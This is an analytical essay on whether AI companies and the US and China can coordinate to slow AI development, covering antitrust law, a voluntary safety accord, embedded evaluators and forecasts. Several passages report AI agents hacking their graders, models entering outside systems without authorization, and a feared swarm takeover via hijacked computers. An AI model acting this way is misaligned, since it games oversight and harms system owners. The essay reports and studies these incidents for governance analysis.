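Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow AI development. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers adopted the same test for dangerous weapons knowledge, a court would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to postpone their next models would look more like a cartel limiting its output, which courts treat much more harshly.

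Arguing that the delay made everyone safer might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable.

A company can still legally slow down alone, though companies fear this most, and companies can lobby together for a law and then obey it. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Without that support, existing law obstructs the mutual restraint that some company leaders say they would prefer.

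### From a pilot study to a White House accord

The developers had begun to accept outside checks before the summer of 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, apart from a few stated exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

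The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the swarm attack that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, made that risk much more concrete. (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) According to Amodei, who cites an investigation by METR, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved similarly could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

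On July 28, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not call for a pause. They were mainly concerned that companies might soon automate AI research, which would affect the speed of progress in ways nobody could predict well.

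The letter kept gaining signatories after publication. Willison (2026) reports 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It probably drew more support because it asked only for the option to slow down, which even someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today can want. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence that these companies would accept a proposed slowdown.

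Amodei went further in September with his three-step plan. In the first step, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked" progress. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

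Other company heads responded most clearly by signing a milder document. On September 29, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA joined Amodei and President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

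1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an earlier federal framework for evaluating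 advanced models was also voluntary, and that in August the White House would not disclose its contents.

The accord and Amodei's plan both include outside assessment and common standards. The accord does not call for employee-like access or limit how fast anyone may improve a model, so every company could sign it without slowing down. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

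OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu adds that, while Altman was speaking at a product launch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

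### What embedded evaluators can check

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had also begun embedded evaluation. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

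Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and question employees. With that access, they should be able to confirm fairly simple facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test, whether it tested the model its staff actually use, or whether it has begun a large training run. Network taps and recomputation are meant to let governments that distrust each other verify similar facts. A small team of evaluators costs much less and is available now, but it relies on staff answering honestly and the company continuing to allow access.

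Even preparing for outside review can expose problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems without authorization. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

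Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than confirming what a company did. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

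Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on Anthropic's internal report, before the new arrangement, so some of their doubts may reflect how little they saw. Closer access can help with that, but it can't supply a reliable test for misalignment, which neither METR nor Anthropic has. Because METR's agreement depended on the models' limited abilities, it will become less reassuring as those abilities grow.

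More access also gave METR more to keep secret. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but redacted nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the new terms do not let Anthropic veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still redact confidential details. METR saw far more for its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research than it had in October. Anthropic redacted much of that assessment, saying that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

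AI companies face a trade-off between transparency and security because the best evidence of dangerous acceleration is partly a guide to achieving it. A competitor therefore has to rely on METR's assessment, which has some value because it doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

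Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for financial auditors, conflicts of interest would probably force METR to turn down the work. Unlike a bank with its regulator, Anthropic can also revoke METR's access at any time.

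Gyges wrote before the October and November reviews, which are blunter than one would expect from a captured evaluator, but the point about authority still stands. Staffing may improve, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. But an evaluator that works with several competitors is an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

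Embedded evaluation also depends on employees who feel free to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

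Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing what the three disclosed. A company has a legitimate reason to control how employees share its secrets. But whoever is right, employees elsewhere may become more cautious with evaluators. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged disagreement over safety. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce this problem. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

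### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved its security and alignment work. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

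Unlike the accord, Anthropic's six-week training delay slowed some work down, and Anthropic didn't wait for a competitor to match it. The direct effect on the industry is probably tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly 5–7% of its length. That estimate seems reasonable, since only one company is delaying training, its other research continues, and its rivals are carrying on.

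A larger effect would have to come from imitation or law. Amodei proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors with little human help), and pacing of the whole frontier. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. If several leading companies each waited six weeks under such a law, none would fall behind the others, and the delay to the frontier should be much closer to the full six weeks.

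### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identify five conditions that make a company more likely to invest in safety when its competitors might not.

| Condition | What it means for a company | How far it held in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects the others to cooperate | Partly. Four companies had accepted the same outside assessor, but close access to Anthropic says nothing about its competitors |
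| Shared upside | It gains a lot if everyone cooperates | Partly. Customers and the public would trust AI more, but nobody had agreed how to share the gains |
| Low exposure | It loses little if it cooperates alone | For short delays, yes. For a year's delay, no |
| Low advantage | It gains little by defecting while the others cooperate | Poorly, since a small lead could grow as AI speeds up AI research |
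| Shared downside | It does badly if nobody cooperates | Increasingly, as incidents at one company alarmed the whole industry |

A short formula shows how these conditions combine. Let g be what a company gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the others cooperate, and let e be what it loses by cooperating when they defect. Cooperation pays if its confidence that the others will cooperate is at least

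e / (e + g).

Shared upside and low advantage raise g, while low exposure and shared downside reduce e. With invented values of 3 for e and 1 for g, the company needs 75% confidence. A smaller step that halved e but left g unchanged would require only 60%. This helps explain why companies began with audits and a delay of weeks.

As with governments, faster AI progress can make an uncontrolled race more frightening, which reduces e, but it can also make a lead more valuable, which reduces g. Cooperation becomes harder if g falls by a larger proportion than e.

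### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, two of the fiercest competitors cooperated on a problem where most of these conditions were favorable. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also moved up to the first half of 2027 their own switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

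Neither company had to slow its research or give up a lead. Publishing the methods might have brought some prestige, but it could have exposed both companies and their customers to attack. Security researchers have also long warned those affected before publishing a flaw. Since each company had made its own discovery, neither had to rely on the other's claim that the danger was real. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

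The statement is good evidence that competitors can quickly agree to withhold dangerous knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree to limit training, because each would have to give up something valuable and know that the others had done the same.

### What prompted the companies to act

These steps depended little on new verification technology. The evaluators at Anthropic use ordinary access to people and documents, and the company admitted them before anyone had set standards for their work. The signatories of the July letter asked for tools that did not yet exist. Concern about the danger created demand for verification, whereas the verification argument is that better tools will make cooperation possible. But the companies have not yet attempted a mutual limit on development, where tools would matter most according to that argument.

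Incidents best explain the accord, whose wording about models that hack other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A changed understanding of the danger better explains the letter, which was mainly about automated research, and the November delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted. In September he had cited both incidents and a changed understanding. The two are hard to separate, because incidents are one of the main ways people learn what their systems might do. METR's pilot assessment, which came before the summer, shows that some cooperation did not require a public failure.

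Critics see less admirable motives. Gyges writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Basu describes the accord as formalizing self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. The companies had reason to want good publicity, and this explains the accord fairly well because signing it required little of them. It explains the October review less well, since Anthropic could have suppressed METR's criticism but let it appear.

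Others suspect Anthropic of seeking protection from competition. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of regulatory capture, and he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which smaller developers can use to catch up. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, though. If a law required evaluation on the scale that Anthropic and Accenture plan, a small company could struggle to pay for it.

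A developer that sincerely wanted to pace AI development would also want rules that bind its competitors, so asking for such rules is not enough on its own to establish its motive. The details of a law would be better evidence. Speed limits on only the largest training runs would mainly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals, while expensive audits for every developer would protect them from smaller competitors.

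## What would confirm or refute the claim

Neither the rival governments nor the leading companies have tried to negotiate a mutual limit on AI development, so the record so far fits several explanations. Events over the next one to three years should help distinguish between them, especially if people write down beforehand what they would expect to see if each were true.

### Four accounts of how feasibility changes

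In its simplest form, the claim is that cooperation becomes a little more feasible each year as tools improve and understanding spreads. Harack and colleagues defend the part about tools, arguing that verification gives states "more political room to maneuver".

NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a July 2026 newsletter, gives an example of changed understanding. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said on a podcast that a treaty with China would have to be "on the table". Harris expected China to get around the safeguards on the strongest American models, so the US government had good reason to delay their release. But routine delays would let China catch up. Harris saw two ways out, either a verifiable treaty or a campaign to disrupt China's AI industry. The newsletter predicts that other hawks will reach the same conclusion as they learn more about AI.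 Some might prefer disruption, though, especially since Harris called verification "very hard".

According to the closing-window account, cooperation becomes more feasible and then less so. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay published at UC San Diego, begins with the failure of tariffs to pull American companies out of China. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies shifted to suppliers in countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Governments were trying to steer some 50,000 exporters, whereas only about two dozen organizations in the US and China work at the AI frontier, and governments can summon their chief executives by name.

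Charlie Andrade, who wrote the essay, expects this advantage to shrink as Chinese developers sell access to their models abroad and open-weight models spread. A rule that would bind if negotiated now might not if negotiated in five years. Andrade doesn't discuss hidden chips, which strengthen the argument because better algorithms let them do more each year. However, even two dozen companies can evade a rule, and today's verification tools are immature. The best time for an agreement may be when the tools are good enough and there are still few developers, if those periods overlap.

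Experts disagree about whether the window for cooperation will close. In a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 46% of respondents expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*).

According to the crisis account, little changes until a disaster frightens governments into acting, regardless of the tools they already have. The hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis fits this account well, but it was a minimal measure. The kind of crisis also matters. More than 70% of CFR's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, while 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it.

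On the politics account, cooperation on AI depends almost entirely on general US-China relations. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the May 2026 summit agreement as promising to end a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety, during which AI became much more capable. Also in May, a contributor to the World Economic Forum's *What's next for US–China relations?* (2026) wrote that much of the political space for even limited cooperation depended on a trade truce due to expire in November. The governments have since extended the truce by two months, so its next expiry will be a small test of this account.

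Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Cold War offers some support, since the superpowers signed arms control agreements while still enemies. NonZero argues that such narrow deals probably won't be enough for AI and calls for deep economic and scientific contact, partly because this would let each country learn informally what the other is doing. If so, better relations would also make verification easier, and the politics and steady-rise accounts would be hard to tell apart.

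### Signs to watch until the end of 2029

The first table gives a starting point for each sign and a threshold for calling it a real change. The thresholds are judgment calls, but setting them now makes it harder to reinterpret the results later.

| Sign | December 2026 | What would count as a clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Published adversarial tests | Lucid's project covers 16 chips; attacks on recomputation had not started | Independent experts attack a complete system on at least 1,000 chips and publish the results |
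| Share of chips accounted for | The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% | Auditors confirm a count of at least 95% in both countries |
| Government support for tools | Scattered funding, and no official US–China test | The two governments test a tool together on a working cluster |
| Level of cooperation | Talks and a planned incident channel | Shared tests of named models, then a checked limit |
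| Statements about shared danger | General language about risks and human control | A joint text names a specific danger, and both sides repeat it during a dispute |
| Response to a serious incident | Australia learned of OpenAI's June intrusion in September | A warning within days, and a new joint commitment within a year |

The second table sets out what should happen if each account is right.

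| Sign | Steady rise | Closing window | Crisis | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tests | Systems pass, and negotiators use the results | Systems pass but cover a shrinking share of dangerous work | Passing changes little before a disaster | Passing changes little while relations are bad |
| Chips accounted for | The share rises, and stricter proposals follow | The share rises, then falls as chips and developers spread | Governments rush to count chips after a disaster | Counting advances only when relations improve |
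| Government support | Grows most years | Comes soon or achieves little | Surges after a disaster | Starts and stops with summits |
| Level of cooperation | Reaches shared tests, with work on limits under way | Advances soon or stalls | Stays put, then jumps | Rises and falls with disputes over trade and Taiwan |
| Official statements | Become more specific each year | Become more specific, but governments control less of the industry | Change suddenly | Warm and cool with relations |
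| Next serious incident | Officials use the channel and existing tools | Investigators struggle to find who is responsible | New commitments follow even if relations are poor | Leads to cooperation in good times and accusations in bad |

How governments respond to an AI incident would probably be the most informative evidence, because it would test several accounts at once. If they adopted strict limits with no means of checking compliance, the account that crises drive cooperation would gain support. If they chose limits that existing tools could check, the tools would have influenced the agreement even though fear prompted it.

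Passing an adversarial test would show much less on its own. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its system can't check undeclared chips or chips without its equipment, so a successful test has to be paired with a reliable count of chips. Other designs are less developed. Cankaya, for example, hopes that critics will attack the proposed reference architecture on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

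Government support for AI verification is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In August 2026, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* urged Britain to start by collaborating on existing projects through its AI Security Institute. Its author, tomsmilton, runs Amodo and acknowledges a commercial interest. If Britain took up the proposal, it might be because ministers already wanted an international agreement or because they wanted to support a British industry.

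Official statements are even weaker evidence. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed human control, but these statements may not reflect what either leader believes. Leaders have reason to hide fear if they expect to bargain and to exaggerate it if they want to slow a rival.

### Results that would count against the claim

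The verification argument would be seriously weakened if a complete system withstood independent attacks and protected its owner's secrets, but negotiators still showed no interest in it. One year without interest would be weak evidence, since governments took decades to get from seismic monitoring to a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Three years would be stronger evidence against the argument, particularly if relations were good and both governments said they feared the same danger.

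Better analytical tools could also make agreement harder, as Daley warns. A sign of this would be governments releasing less information as inspectors' software improved.

The strongest evidence against the understanding argument would be countries racing faster after learning more about each other's capabilities. For example, China's leaders might learn from talks or a published chip count that China was further behind than they had thought, and then speed up its largest projects. Analysts would have to compare this with the earlier trend, because AI companies were already adding compute quickly. The finding would be much stronger if the American government responded similarly after discovering that its lead was small.

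If governments reached a strict agreement before verification tools were ready, that would count against the idea that they need better verification before they can agree. The tools might still be useful, since the agreement could later collapse without them.

The best evidence for the claim would be a government changing its demands because of a technical result. The United States did this in 1962, when better seismic data led it to ask for fewer inspections. An AI equivalent would be a negotiator accepting fewer data center visits after a joint test of network taps.

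### What forecasters expect

Most public forecasts come from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, where people bet with play money. Small differences in how the questions are worded matter. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about when the US and China will have signed such a treaty. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about when they will be party to one, which can also require ratification. Metaculus has a separate question about an agreement to limit frontier development, and Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* is about a less demanding step that doesn't require China to participate.

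The Manifold questions are more specific. *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* includes a treaty that uses security features in chips. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires serious enforcement. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) requires an official joint commitment to specific tests, and mutual recognition of separate national tests does not count.

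| Question | Date of forecast | Chance | People forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 9% | 144 |
| Both "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 | 22 a month later |
| A treaty of that kind "signed by the US and China" (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 | 19 |
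| New AI safety organization with at least three G7 countries before 2029 (Metaculus) | July 2026 | 35% | 86 |
| US–China AI treaty, "potentially non-binding", that uses chip security features, by 2030 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 34% | 3 |
| Enforced international moratorium by the end of 2033 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 23% | 9 |
| Official US–China commitment to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | April 2026 | 25% | 0 |

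The 9% figure deserves the most weight because it is recent and comes from the largest group. But it predates the September summit and depends heavily on what counts as a limit. The 25% in the last row is almost meaningless because nobody had traded on the question, and the automated system that wrote it estimated 7%. The treaty questions also had few forecasters. By August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed the "party to" forecast for 2030 at 16%, down from 19% a month earlier.

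A 9% chance before 2029 is about 4% a year over the time remaining. The July 2025 treaty forecast implies 4% to 5% a year until 2030 and about 3% a year in the 2030s. If cooperation were becoming steadily more feasible, the yearly chance should rise. A falling chance fits a closing window better, but it could also mean that forecasters were unsure whether a treaty was possible at all and would take each year without one as evidence that it was not.

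CFR's survey ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and received 362 responses. Asked to place AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fully coherent to fully fragmented, more than 80% of respondents chose the fragmented half. A plurality thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to a binding multilateral one, which Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call "a dim prospect". They also write that over 70% consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how much each event would matter if it happened, rather than which event was most likely to trigger change.

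The survey is useful mainly as a record of opinion in American foreign policy circles. CFR recruited its own members and those of a linked network of institutes, and did not aim for a representative sample. Of the respondents who gave details, 84% were based in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. CFR also asked about a binding treaty with verification by 2035, but the written summary gives no figures for the responses.

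A more recent forecast covers deliberate delay of any kind, with or without China. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, December 8, 2026) reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay the arrival of AI that matches top human experts, and that the delay would be a year or more. Much of the variation in the forecasts of longer delays came from disagreement about a US–China deal and about how quickly China would catch up without one. The panel also thought government action was more likely after a catastrophe, which fits the crisis account.

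Predictions made just before the September summit were fairly accurate. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little agreement. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026), published the next day, judged a sweeping slowdown unlikely but narrower cooperation possible. Within days, the US and China had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. This shows that experts can predict the outcome of an upcoming meeting, but not that they can predict a treaty several years away.

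Plan A gives a deal like the one it proposes a 5–20% chance. Together, the better forecasts suggest that a US–China limit on AI development is unlikely in the next few years but far from impossible. They don't show whether better tools would change those odds.

### Why the evidence will be hard to interpret

Even a large improvement in feasibility might produce no visible result. Suppose better tools and understanding doubled the yearly chance of an agreement from 4% to 8%. The chance of no agreement within three years would still be 78%, compared with 88% without the improvement. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the improvement was real should lower that estimate only to about 47% after three years without an agreement. A signed agreement within that time should raise it to about 66%. The smaller steps in the tables matter because they can happen more often than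 treaties.

A desire to cooperate may also lead to technical progress, rather than result from it. Governments fund verification tools when they already want an agreement, so funding will tend to come before cooperation even if the tools do nothing to bring it about.

Political will can drive technical progress and strategic understanding as well as cooperation. A frightening incident might lead a government to fund tools, share information and open negotiations in the same month. All three would then increase together, which would seem to support the claim even if fear had caused all three.

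### A comparison that could separate the causes

Comparing AI topics within the US–China relationship can reduce these problems. Leaders, trade disputes and most crises affect every topic at about the same time, but verification tools mature at different speeds. Harack and colleagues expect better checks for data centers than for AI-enabled weapons. If the verification argument is right, cooperation should deepen faster on data centers than on weapons once the data center tools work.

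Suppose researchers score cooperation on each topic from 1 (talks) to 3 (limits that are checked), and every topic starts at 1. Three years later, topics with working tools average 1.8 and the others average 1.3. The others rose by 0.3 without new tools, so better relations or greater fear probably raised scores on all topics by about that much. If both groups would otherwise have risen equally, the tools added about 0.5 of the 0.8 rise in the first group.

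That assumption fails if governments fund tools mainly for the topics on which they already hope to agree. Before the tools mature, researchers should therefore record how much each government wants an agreement on each topic. They should also give more weight to technical progress that began for reasons unrelated to an AI treaty, such as the uses stock exchanges developed for network taps.

The comparison offers little evidence so far, because none of the official US–China steps included inspections. It will become more informative if the two governments start discussing rules they intend to verify.

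Strategic understanding is harder to study this way, because outsiders rarely know what each government has learned. A negotiation exercise with former American and Chinese officials could help. Organizers would randomly choose which teams learned their rival's true position and, separately, whether inspectors had a 20% or an 80% chance of catching a violation. Because of the random assignment, political will could not explain a consistent difference between the groups. If teams that learned they were behind raced more often, the claim that understanding makes cooperation more feasible would need an exception for them. Players would have nothing real at stake, though, so the results would show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.
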